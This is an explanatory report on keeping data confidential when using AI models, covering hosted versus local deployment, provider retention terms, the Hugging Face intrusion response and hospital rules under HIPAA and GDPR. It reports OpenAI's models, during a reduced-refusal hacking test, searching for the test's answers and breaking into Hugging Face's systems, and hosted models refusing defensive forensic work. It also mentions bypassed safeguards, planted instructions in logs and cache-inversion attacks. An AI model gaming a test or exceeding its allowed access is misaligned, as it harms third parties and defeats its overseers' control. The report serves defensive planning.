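# Data Confidentiality and Local AI Deployment in Sensitive Work

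## Where data goes when an AI model processes it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, usually run in data centres operated by their developer or a cloud company. Anyone who wants an answer about a document must first send it there. Hospitals, courts, security teams and intelligence agencies hold material they are not allowed to send, or would be unwise to send. With local deployment, the organisation runs the model on machines it controls, so the document stays within the organisation.

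The weights that move in that case are the learned numbers that make the model work. The developer of a closed model does not publish its weights. Most customers use a closed model over a network as a hosted model, which runs on a provider's or cloud company's machines. *AI Privacy Risks and Mitigations in LLMs* (2025), a report that an outside expert wrote for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), says these customers "rely entirely on the provider's privacy safeguards". Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data private or attach a restrictive licence. Once its files are in place, a local model needs no internet connection, so it can run on an isolated (or air-gapped) network, which has none.

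### The path of a request

Suppose a clinic has chosen a hosted model to list every medication change in a folder of scanned letters from hospital specialists. One letter records that a patient has begun treatment for opioid dependence.

A patient's letter starts on the clinic's computer, where anyone with a login can open it. The application that talks to the model may create a second copy. For companies that use Anthropic's Claude models through its desktop and coding applications, Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a default of six years for stored transcripts of sessions on users' machines, unless the company chooses another period or has a zero-retention arrangement. Many applications also search a folder and attach whatever they find to the user's question, so a question about one patient can send another patient's letter outside the clinic.

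Encryption hides the letter's text from the internet company and anyone else on the network, but not the size and timing of the packets. Models produce answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most services send each token or small batch as soon as it is ready, so packet sizes reflect word lengths. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much an eavesdropper could learn from this. They sent 28 models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could identify 5 to 20% of the money-laundering conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic. Padding the packets, batching the tokens and injecting dummy packets each weakened the attack, but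 none stopped it. The observer can detect a topic chosen in advance but cannot read the text. This leak is minor for a clinic, whose traffic everyone already assumes is medical, but more serious for an investigator who needs to keep the subject secret.

Encryption ends at the provider's front end, which may belong to another company. When a request goes to one of OpenAI's US or EU addresses, the network company Cloudflare decrypts it for OpenAI within the chosen region. Cloudflare's machines therefore handle a clinic's letter in readable form, even though the clinic signed with OpenAI.

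Safety classifiers, which are automated filters, then check prompts and answers for signs of misuse. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and others in its own data centres, runs these filters on every prompt and answer as the service processes them, and the filters store no text. Scanned documents need particular care because providers check images for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even when the customer has a zero-retention agreement, and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, reserves a similar right in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A paediatric letter with a clinical photograph could plausibly trigger such a filter, and a stranger would then review it.

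The letter now reaches the memory of the processor that runs the model. For every token of the letter, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It needs them again for each token of the answer, so the machine saves them in the KV cache. The cache grows in proportion to the text. In *LLMs in Cloud*, Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) put it at tens of gigabytes per session for long documents, on machines that serve many customers at once.

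The numbers in the cache look nothing like the original text, but Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) turned them back into text in *Shadow in the Cache*. Their attacker has the cache and the model's weights, as a provider does. Starting at the first position in the text, the attacker runs candidate tokens through a private copy of the model until one produces a cache entry that matches the captured one, then moves on to the next position. Testing the most likely tokens first makes the search fast. Luo and colleagues write that services almost always leave the cache unencrypted while they work on it, because encrypting gigabytes of data would delay the answer too much. They propose a scrambling method that in most cases adds less than 1% to the response time.

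Other customers on the same machine are a lesser danger. Providers save computation by reusing cached work when two prompts contain the same text. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how someone with an ordinary account could exploit this by submitting guesses at another customer's prompt and watching for signs that the service has reused the cache. Luo and colleagues doubt that this works in practice, because common serving software reuses the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker has to guess a whole block at once, and the number of possible blocks is roughly a 1 followed by 80 zeros. But that count treats every sequence of tokens as equally likely, and clinic letters follow templates. An attacker who knows the template and lacks only a surname has far fewer possibilities to try. A provider can prevent the attack by never sharing a cache between customers, but the service then runs slower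 and uses more memory.

Copies remain after the clinic receives the answer. By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It may also hold an encrypted copy of the KV cache on the processor's machine for up to 24 hours. If the clinic uploads the letter as a file for repeated use, the file stays until someone deletes it.

Only some of the provider's staff can read the logs. Microsoft's reviewers are employees, and they may open a prompt only if the monitoring system has flagged it or it belongs to a suspicious pattern. They also need a manager's approval and a secured workstation. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps everything for 30 days but lets no employee read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a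 log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

Data can remain on a company's servers after a user deletes it. Companies back up their storage in case a disk fails, and a deleted record can survive in those backups until they expire. OpenAI removes some objects from its servers only 30 days after a customer deletes them. A court can also order a company to stop deleting data. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing a copyright case about the use of *The New York Times*' articles in training, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The continuing duty ended that October, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), a summary by the law firm Duane Morris. OpenAI told business customers with zero-retention agreements that the order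 did not affect them because the company had never stored their data. Courts can also order a company to disclose stored logs to others. In March 2026 a magistrate judge told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs to the newspapers and authors suing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### Four promises that buyers confuse

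A provider that calls its service private may be promising not to train on the data, not to store it, not to let people access it, or not to expose it during processing.

When a provider promises not to train on customer data, a letter sent to its model will not be used to build a future model, which might memorise it and repeat it to strangers. OpenAI has made this the default for API customers since March 2023. It still keeps logs for 30 days, so it can store the letter without breaking the promise.

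Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. It has exceptions that matter to a clinic. Anthropic says it may keep content for up to two years if its automated systems flag it, and it does not normally offer zero retention on its most capable models. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

Providers offer separate terms for data storage and human access. Under one OpenAI arrangement, the company stores prompts in encrypted logs but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. Buyers also have to ask which company's staff can see their data. AWS's *Data retention* lists levels of permission for Amazon's cloud service, from no storage, to storage under each model's own policy, to review by Amazon's staff. Customers who want to use Claude Fable 5.2 on that service must accept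 the review, but Amazon does not share the content with Anthropic, the model's developer.

Exposure during processing is the hardest to rule out. Even if a service keeps its promises about training, storage and staff access, a letter sent to it can still be readable in a processor's memory for the seconds it takes to produce an answer. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers no retention, no access by its personnel, and no training unless they opt in. It does not promise that its machines never hold readable text, and an ordinary hosted service could not. An intruder who controls the machine during those seconds can copy the letter, whatever the contract says about storage.

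### Four ways to bring a model to the data

In a private cloud, the customer uses a hosted model inside its own account or reserved area at a cloud company. This can keep the data from the model's developer. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, developers cannot access the accounts where Amazon runs their models. However, the cloud company still operates the machines.

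An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a machine, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The hardware can produce a signed report, called an attestation, that lets the customer check which software the enclave is running before sending anything to it.

Some developers install a closed model on the customer's own machines without publishing its weights. The customer's data then stays in-house, but the customer still depends on the developer for the licence and new versions.

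With an open-weight model, a clinic downloads the weights and runs them on its own hardware. No provider receives the prompts, but the clinic has to choose, run and secure the model itself.

### Five questions for choosing among them

The clinic's legal duty to its patients restricts where it can send their data, as may any agreements with the hospitals that wrote the letters. These restrictions may permit more than the staff assume. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic both sign agreements that allow healthcare customers to send them patient information. A court seal or a secrecy classification may not allow such an arrangement.

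A clinic buying an AI system needs to specify who must not see its data, and "anyone outside the clinic" is too vague to guide the purchase. If a patient with an opioid prescription is in a custody dispute, the main risk is the other side's lawyer, who will ask for stored records months later. An engineer who might glimpse the patient's letter in a processor's memory matters much less. A clinic that treats politicians could reasonably rank these two risks the other way.

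The right deployment depends on which party a clinic wants to keep out. Zero data retention offers considerable protection against a lawyer seeking records, because the provider cannot produce what it never kept, though the clinic's own copy remains within the lawyer's reach. It offers little protection against an engineer at the provider. Product names don't reliably show which company processes the data. If the clinic buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes its data; if it buys the similarly named Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does. A local model removes both companies, but the clinic's own employees and any intruder on its network could still read the data, and they may always have been the likelier readers.

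*How can the clinic check the claim?* A Microsoft customer with permission to turn off storage for abuse monitoring can check that the ContentLogging setting is "false". This can catch a clerical mistake, but the customer is still relying on Microsoft's word about its own machines. Attestation provides evidence that does not depend only on the operator's word. With a local model, the clinic can run a cruder test by unplugging the network cable and seeing whether the model still answers.

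Providers keep logs partly because some abuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Catching this requires cross-session monitoring, which means looking for misuse across many requests, sessions or accounts, so someone has to keep the data for a time. The clinic's letters involve no such misuse, but a provider that cannot look at them cannot confirm this directly. If the clinic moves to an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider will notice when an employee uses the model to draft forged prescriptions. The clinic can keep its own logs to detect this, but it then has another store of patient data to protect.

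## Security teams: analysing an intrusion without releasing the evidence

Unlike a clinic, which knows roughly what its letters contain, a security team that has just found an intruder on its network does not yet know what is in its evidence, and much of its work is finding out.

Most of the evidence is logs, the records that servers and security software write whenever someone signs in, runs a command or opens a file. The team also collects programs the intruder left and any files the intruder had packaged to steal. This material may include passwords and access keys that still work, the addresses of internal machines, parts of customer records, and working attack code.

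If a security team pastes a log containing a live access key into a hosted model, the provider may keep the key in its logs, and a thief who reaches those logs can use it. The thief could also use any internal addresses there to find the next system to attack. A company that has promised to share its customers' data only with named suppliers breaks that promise if it sends customer records to an AI provider that isn't on the list. The evidence may also end up in court, where the other side can ask who has handled it. Forensic examiners are turning to local models partly for that reason, according to *Bits and Chunks of Evidence with AI* (Miglianti, 2026).

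The team could remove the secrets or revoke the stolen keys before sending anything, but only if it has already found them. Intruders often encode what they steal so that a simple search will miss it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion in July 2026. After decoding the intruder's files, its staff found about four times as many exposed secrets as they had at first, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). A redaction tool working from the first search would have missed about three-quarters of them. A company can revoke every key it owns, but that takes time, and the team needs its analysis in the meantime.

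### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Over several days that July, a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and some internal data.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in when its alert-sorting system, which uses a language model, connected several weak signals. The alerts began on Saturday 11 July, according to *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, a Chinese summary by 鲍 of co-founder Thomas Wolf's *Financial Times* article about the incident. But the system did not rate the intrusion as critical, so it did not page the engineer on call, and the team lost time. The last intruder action the company recovered was on the afternoon of Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

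The team closed the entry route, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the credentials it knew the intruder had touched. It then had to work out what else had happened. The agents had left more than 17,000 recorded events. Most of their actions had failed, and the few that succeeded were scattered among the failures across several systems. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as calling it "impractical" to reconstruct this by hand.

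The team first tried hosted models. Analysing the logs meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company did not name the models at first, but its later technical timeline identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Some requests evidently went through, but not enough to finish the analysis.

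Anthropic had reason to be strict at the time. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that in June the US government had used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 after reports that someone had bypassed its safeguards on hacking tasks.

The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released a month earlier. It ran the model on its own machines, using a version that Nvidia had quantised, meaning that each weight was stored with fewer digits to save memory. Agents built on GLM-5.2 read the whole log, rebuilt the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. They also extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces the team could search for on other machines. The model helped work out how the intruder had encoded the stolen data, which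 is how the team found the additional secrets.

Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. That is the company's estimate, not a timed comparison. Its disclosure gives no error rate for the model.

The technical timeline, published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the intruder accessed five datasets of customer content. The intruder also read some records of customers' searches. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, adds that the agents obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

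The analysis left some doubts. The logs were full of the agents' monologues and scattered test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face could not tell whether this code was harmless, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rob T. Lee, a former research chief at the security training organisation SANS, recommends rebuilding rather than trusting an account of the attack that may rest on false evidence. A model that reads logs quickly can narrow down what to rebuild, but it can also present an attacker's false claims as fact in its summary.

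On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had caused the intrusion. The company had been measuring their hacking ability in an internal test, with refusals reduced, and the models had searched for the test's answers. Its monitoring had raised alerts about the test environment on 27 June and 5 July, before the break-in, but OpenAI did not begin the investigation that led to Hugging Face until 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found in that investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

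Hugging Face did its first analysis without knowing who the intruder was. If its staff had used OpenAI's hosted models, they would have sent the evidence to the company responsible for the break-in. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability and legal discovery among the questions the case leaves open, so the two companies could have ended up opposing each other in a lawsuit. Few victims will discover that their AI provider was the attacker, but a team rarely knows who was involved early in an investigation, and it cannot take back evidence it has already sent.

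### Refusals and confidentiality

Hugging Face moved to a local model because hosted models refused to do the work. It had been willing to send attack data to those models, and it described keeping the data and credentials in-house as "a second benefit". The incident is therefore good evidence that refusals can stop an investigation, but weaker evidence that security teams will give up hosted models to protect confidentiality.

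In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia calls privacy probably one of the biggest reasons to use a local model in forensics. DeGrazia also cites the cost of processing large volumes of data, and providers' content restrictions and rate limits, which suit an average user better than an analyst with millions of log lines. DeGrazia teaches a course on local models but still recommends commercial ones where they do the job better.

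Hugging Face would have got more of the second benefit by starting with a local model. A provider's filter can block a request only after it arrives, so the attack code in the blocked requests had already left the company. Anthropic, as noted earlier, may keep flagged content for up to two years. Hugging Face does not list credentials among the contents of those requests, but another team's requests might include them. If a provider refuses a request that contains a live key, the team gets no answer and the provider may still keep the key.

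Filters can block legitimate investigators because a defender and an attacker can send identical text. An investigator who has captured a malicious program might ask a model what the program does, and so might a criminal who has bought it and wants to adapt it. Adding "I am an incident responder" to the prompt proves nothing, because the criminal can write that too. Loosening the filter to let more investigators through would therefore also help more criminals.

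Hugging Face acknowledged this trade-off. It wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was sharing the feedback with the providers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, argued instead that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle "without issue".

That argument assumes that anyone a hosted model refuses can run GLM-5.2 instead. Some attackers can. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research arm, reports that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own machines after providers banned them. But it says most organisations lack the staff and hardware to do what Hugging Face did, and the same is presumably true of many criminals. Safeguards on hosted models can still hinder those criminals, even though they do little against a capable state. The safeguards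 also hinder defenders who have no local model.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, pointed out that the provider may also flag the investigator's account during the incident. A provider that sees attack code has grounds to suspect the customer, and a suspension could cut off the company's other uses of the model. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Delangue has campaigned against restricting them, but the risk exists regardless.

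### Trusted access programmes

If a provider cannot tell from a request who is asking, it can check the person's identity in advance. In a trusted access programme, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, the provider relaxes some refusals for users it has vetted. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to extend its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic restricts access to its most capable hacking models through Project Glasswing, according to SC Media.

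Under OpenAI's published rules as of June 2026, companies and individual practitioners could apply if they did authorised security work on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. They might have to describe this work and prove their identity. OpenAI also considered how much they could strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favour a large security firm over a small hospital's two-person IT department.

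OpenAI reviews each request before granting access, and its rules set no deadline. It had admitted Hugging Face by 21 July, eight days after the intrusion's last recorded action. By then the analysis on GLM-5.2 was well under way, and OpenAI knew that its own models had caused the intrusion. An ordinary victim applying during an incident can't count on the same attention.

OpenAI lets approved users do more security work with its models. In June, anyone could use GPT-5.5 for tasks such as reviewing code and fixing vulnerabilities. Vetted users could also use it to analyse malware and check whether a reported vulnerability was real. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, required further approval and was for work such as writing exploits and mounting authorised attacks. OpenAI mentioned malware analysis in its descriptions of both approval levels, so an investigator with a captured payload might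 not know which approval the job needed until a filter blocked the request.

Vetted users still run into refusals. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* continues to prohibit users from creating or deploying malware, stealing data or doing unauthorised testing, and other filters also apply. If a filter blocks a clearly defensive request, OpenAI asks the user to contact support with the exact message, the time and a redacted description of the task. That process is of little use while an intruder is still on the network, though it may be acceptable for less urgent work.

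OpenAI also tells customers to keep a separate workspace for this access and use it only for internal security work. A consultancy may analyse a client's systems if the client explicitly authorises it, but it cannot pass its access on to the client. All of this takes time to set up, so a team that wants to rely on the programme should apply long before it needs access.

Even then, the programme does not change where the evidence goes. A vetted team still sends its logs to the same provider and has to arrange zero data retention separately. A provider that has loosened its refusals also has more reason to want records of how the team uses the model. Trusted access would have helped Hugging Face with the problem that stopped its analysis, but it does not help a team whose contracts forbid sending customer data to an AI provider.

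### Having a model ready before an incident

Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, says that a tested model counts as a fallback but an exception process does not.

Many of the people giving this advice have something to sell. Hugging Face hosts open models, SANS teaches courses on using them, and Cisco sells security products. The case still supports their advice. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch to an open-weight model during an incident, because running such models is its business, yet Cisco Talos says the switch delayed its response. A company without suitable processors can wait months for them to be delivered.

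Cisco Talos suggests several alternatives to buying the hardware, but they all address model refusals better than confidentiality. A team can rent machines from a company that runs whatever model the customer chooses and adds no filters. The evidence still goes to that company, and the team may have to use shared machines if dedicated ones are unavailable. Several firms in an industry could pay for a shared model, but each would be sending its evidence to a system that its competitors help govern, and an attack on many of the firms could leave them all waiting to use it at once.

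The cheapest suggestion is a gateway that sends every prompt to a hosted model and passes any refused prompt to a smaller local one. This exposes confidential evidence, because the provider receives every prompt, including those its model refuses. A team can instead route prompts by content, sending raw logs and captured files straight to the local model. General questions, such as how a particular kind of log records a failed sign-in, can go to the hosted model, since they reveal nothing confidential and the hosted model will often be stronger.

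A closed incident is a good test of a candidate model because the team already knows what happened. Staff give the model the original logs, compare its timeline with the one they established, and count the stolen credentials it misses and the events it invents. They should also count refusals, since open-weight models can refuse too. Cisco Talos recommends tracking the refusal rate routinely. The team should run the same test on any hosted model it uses, provided it can first remove everything sensitive from the old logs.

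The test should include misleading material like the fake rootkits in Hugging Face's logs. It should also include instructions for the model to ignore certain events, because an attacker who thinks an AI may read the logs can put such instructions in a file name or command.

Each team needs its own test because there is little published evidence. *Evaluating LLMs as a Bridge Between Cyber Threats and Business Risk* (Aguilar, 2026) tested five ways of prompting an open-weight model that can run locally, using real incident reports. An AI grader and a human analyst scored the answers. But the model's task was to explain the business risk to executives, working from reports that people had already written. Success at that task would not show that a model can find one stolen key among 17,000 log entries. For raw logs, the main public example is still Hugging Face's account of its own success,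 which covers a single incident at a company with unusual expertise.

The team also has to decide where to run the model. At Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator-level control of one of the company's clusters (groups of servers managed together) and a privileged foothold in another. An intruder with that much control over the machine running the analysis could read the investigators' questions and findings, delete the evidence, or shut the model down.

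The safest place to run the model is an isolated network with its own accounts, none of which share a password or key with the production systems. Staff copy the evidence onto this network and transfer the findings out by hand or through a one-way link. They need to control who can use the model, since one that will explain any attack code is also useful to a dishonest employee. They should also install the weights and the software that runs them ahead of time, because the team may have to cut the connection needed to download them during an incident.

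## Hospitals: using models on patient records

Patient records are confidential, but hospitals have good reason to use models on them. Doctors record much of what matters, such as why they stopped a drug or what a scan showed, in free text that ordinary database software cannot sort. US law lets a hospital send these records to a hosted model under the right contract. Many hospitals keep them on site anyway, because of their own policies, agreements with other institutions or stricter national rules.

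### What the law allows

The main US law on patient records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It protects information about a person's health, care or medical bills if the information identifies that person or could reasonably be used to do so. A hospital may share this information with an outside company that works on its behalf, called a business associate, once the two have signed a business associate agreement (BAA).

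The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces these rules. In its guidance on cloud computing, HHS confirms that a hospital may store and process patient information on a cloud company's machines under a BAA. The guidance covers cloud services in general, but the same rule applies to a provider that runs a model on a discharge letter, because the provider is processing patient information for the hospital.

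The business associate agreement (BAA) sets out what the provider may do with the records and requires it to safeguard them, report security incidents, and return or destroy them when the contract ends, if feasible. The provider also becomes directly liable under HIPAA. A hospital that uploads records without a BAA breaks the law even if nothing leaks, and HHS has reached a settlement with one organisation that stored the records of more than 3,000 people this way. A company that holds only encrypted records and has no key is still a business associate, so a hospital that rents an enclave also needs a BAA.

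HIPAA allows a hospital to send records to servers outside the United States, provided it has weighed the added risk. It gives the hospital no automatic right to audit the provider, so a hospital that wants this right must negotiate it. HHS does not certify products, so "HIPAA compliant" on a vendor's website is the vendor's own description. A separate federal rule covers records from addiction treatment programmes, which could include the letter about opioid dependence in the clinic's folder, and states can add their own limits.

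*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable individual. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical care provided under the responsibility of someone bound by professional secrecy. A hospital that relies on this exception may still hire an outside company to process the data, but Article 28 requires their contract to allow audits, a requirement HIPAA does not have. Sending the data outside the EU needs a further legal basis. These rules do not ban hosted models, but Article 9 lets member states add their own conditions.

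Under section 203 of Germany's criminal code, a doctor who reveals a patient's secret without authority faces up to a year in prison. Since a reform in 2017, doctors may give an outside service provider the confidential information it needs for its work, but they must make sure the provider is bound to secrecy. A doctor who fails to do so can face charges if the provider then reveals a secret. A German hospital can therefore use a hosted model lawfully, but its doctors have a more personal reason to be cautious than their American colleagues.

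In the United States, using a local model is often a hospital's policy choice, and two research teams in Houston made opposite choices. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) start from the position that dental notes "cannot leave the institution", although they also write that cloud processing depends on institutional review and contracts. For *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) sent the notes of 96 young cancer patients at Texas Children's Hospital to eight models on Amazon's cloud, under a business associate agreement (BAA) that rules out keeping the prompts or training on them.

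Private agreements can be stricter than HIPAA. Hospitals share records for research under data use agreements, which often forbid researchers from sending notes to a hosted model, according to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026).

### Using Anthropic's newest models under an agreement

A BAA covers particular products in particular settings, so a hospital that has signed one can still mistakenly send records to a product or setting it doesn't cover. Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models and which include Claude Fable 5.2, are a detailed example.

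Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists three ways to use the covered models on patient information. Staff can use the chat application on an Enterprise plan once the hospital's account owner switches on the HIPAA setting and accepts the agreement. The hospital's own software can call the models through an API account that Anthropic has set up for HIPAA use. Staff can also run Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agents for programming and office work, on their own computers if the hospital applies a further HIPAA configuration. In this last arrangement, which Anthropic calls "local mode", the application runs locally, but the model is still hosted and the records still go to Anthropic.

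A hospital that buys Claude through another company's cloud generally needs that company's agreement instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic's help pages conflict on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. The page on Covered Models excludes services bought through third-party clouds, but the feature-by-feature guide lists Claude in Foundry among the services Anthropic's agreement covers. A hospital using Foundry should get written confirmation of whether Anthropic's agreement covers it.

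A hospital mainly gives up zero data retention, which it can normally combine with a BAA only on Anthropic's other models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily get zero data retention for the Fable models in their internal applications, but Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement.

The hospital also loses some features. An API account set up for HIPAA cannot use Anthropic's batch service, which handles many requests as one job, so a hospital that wants to sort ten years of discharge letters has to send them as ordinary requests. The account also cannot store files with Anthropic for repeated use, run code on Anthropic's machines or have the model retrieve web pages. Connectors, which link Claude to services such as email and file storage, work, but the agreement does not cover data they pass to other companies, so the hospital needs its own agreements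 with those companies.

The greatest danger is a feature that staff can use but the BAA does not cover. Claude Code's extensions for two popular families of code editor are not covered, yet they run without any action by the account owner. A hospital programmer who pastes a patient's record into one of them sends it outside the BAA, although pasting it into Claude Code's terminal version would be covered under the HIPAA configuration. Anthropic tells account owners to warn their staff about such features, but a hospital would do better to block them wherever its settings allow.

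### Removing identifiers from free text

A US hospital can avoid needing a BAA by de-identifying its records, which means removing whatever could identify the patient. HIPAA does not restrict de-identified information, and a cloud company that receives nothing else is not a business associate.

HHS recognises two methods for de-identifying patient records. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical training judges that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons. HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk of identification.

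Safe Harbor is fairly simple to apply to a database, where surnames have their own field. In a doctor's note, a surname can appear anywhere, next to abbreviations that only the hospital's staff understand. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. A note can also identify someone without naming them. If it mentions that the patient is the executive vice president of the state university, the hospital has to remove that too. Palacios and colleagues cite a study that used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in Washington State hospital discharge data, which contained no names or addresses.

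Palacios and colleagues measured how often software misses identifiers. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in 100 cancer notes, and the researchers tested how many each program removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hosted model, did best overall, removing 96% and missing 211, or about two per note. TiDE, a tool Stanford built for this job, missed about 24%, though it ran without the list of patients' details that it normally uses.

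Many of the model's misses were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. When the team listed such terms in the prompt, Sonnet's misses of this kind fell from 61 to 13, and it removed about 97.5% of all identifiers, but more than one per note remained. The annotators had also missed some identifiers. The models removed 414 items that nobody had marked, and when an expert checked 49 of them, all were real identifiers. The true number of identifiers in the notes and the true error rate are therefore unknown.

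A hospital that removes identifiers from patient records so that it can use a hosted model must first decide where to remove them. Burkin tested a program that does this on site, using one workstation with a 16 GB graphics card. It combines fixed rules, a small model trained on clinical notes, and Google's open-weight Gemma 4. If any part fails, the program returns nothing, so that a crash cannot be mistaken for a clean note. In its most cautious setting, it missed 10 of 889 identifiers in intensive-care nursing notes. But nearly half of the passages it removed contained no identifier, so the low miss rate came with a loss of clinical text.

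On discharge summaries, the same setting missed about 5% of identifiers. The summaries came from a research collection whose publishers had removed the identifiers, and Burkin filled the gaps with invented ones. Nearly all the misses were names inserted where the text gave little clue to what had been removed, so the rate on original summaries could differ. When Burkin had the model check its own findings, the results got worse because the model discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

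A program that misses few identifiers can still miss an important one. *ClinFly* describes a program for medical reports in languages other than English. It removed 443 of the 449 identifiers in 50 reports. Three of the six it missed were place names, but the other three were the maiden name of a patient's mother. Many of the patients were children with rare disorders, and a family name could easily identify them.

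De-identification is still useful as a second layer of protection for a hospital with a BAA, because any name it misses goes to a company already obliged to protect it. Without a BAA, sending a missed name may be an unlawful disclosure. De-identification suits research better than care, because a doctor who asks for a patient's medication changes needs the dates that Safe Harbor removes.

### A local model at University Hospital Bonn

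Doctors at University Hospital Bonn can give a model full patient records, including names, because the hospital runs the model itself. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, the approvals it needed and a one-week trial. The researchers published the software so that other hospitals can copy it.

The system runs on one server with eight Nvidia A100 processors in the hospital's data centre. For the trial, it served a quantised version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. Staff reach the system through a chat page in their browser.

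The team divided the server's software among three network zones. The first accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network and passes them to the second, which holds the chat application and the model and has no route to the internet. The optional third zone handles the few outgoing connections the system needs, such as one to the hospital's staff directory, which checks logins. These connections can reach only fixed addresses inside the hospital. A firewall on the server separately enforces the same limits, so a mistake in the zones would not by itself allow connections outside the hospital.

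The team designed the system assuming that an attacker might already control part of it. They therefore focused heavily on outgoing traffic, because malicious code does less harm if it cannot send the records anywhere. The table shows the threats the team considered and its main defences.

| Threat | Main defences |
|---|---|
| The downloaded weights, or the code that loads them, contain hidden instructions to send data out | No route to the internet; firewall on the server |
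| Someone has planted malware in one of the open-source components | Firewall on the server; continuous monitoring of the isolation |
| An attacker smuggles data out through the login connection | A dedicated relay that reaches only fixed addresses and checks the directory's certificate |
| An attacker takes over the chat application | Strict filtering of incoming requests; minimal privileges for the application; firewall on the server |
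| An attacker steals passwords or encryption keys from the server | Keys held in memory; restricted write access to storage |

Automated tests check these defences, for example by trying to reach public websites from inside the system. Staff can repeat the tests after each update, in case a changed setting has weakened the defences. A monitor also runs alongside the system and shuts the software down if a forbidden connection becomes possible.

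The system also needed approval from five parts of the hospital. The board provided the money and formal authority. The data protection officer asked for a written assessment and limited chat storage to 30 days. The information security officer required a live audit. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and the hospital did not collect usage statistics to monitor staff. The compliance department concluded that the hospital was a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act, with duties such as human oversight and staff training. Employees must therefore complete a course before they can log in.

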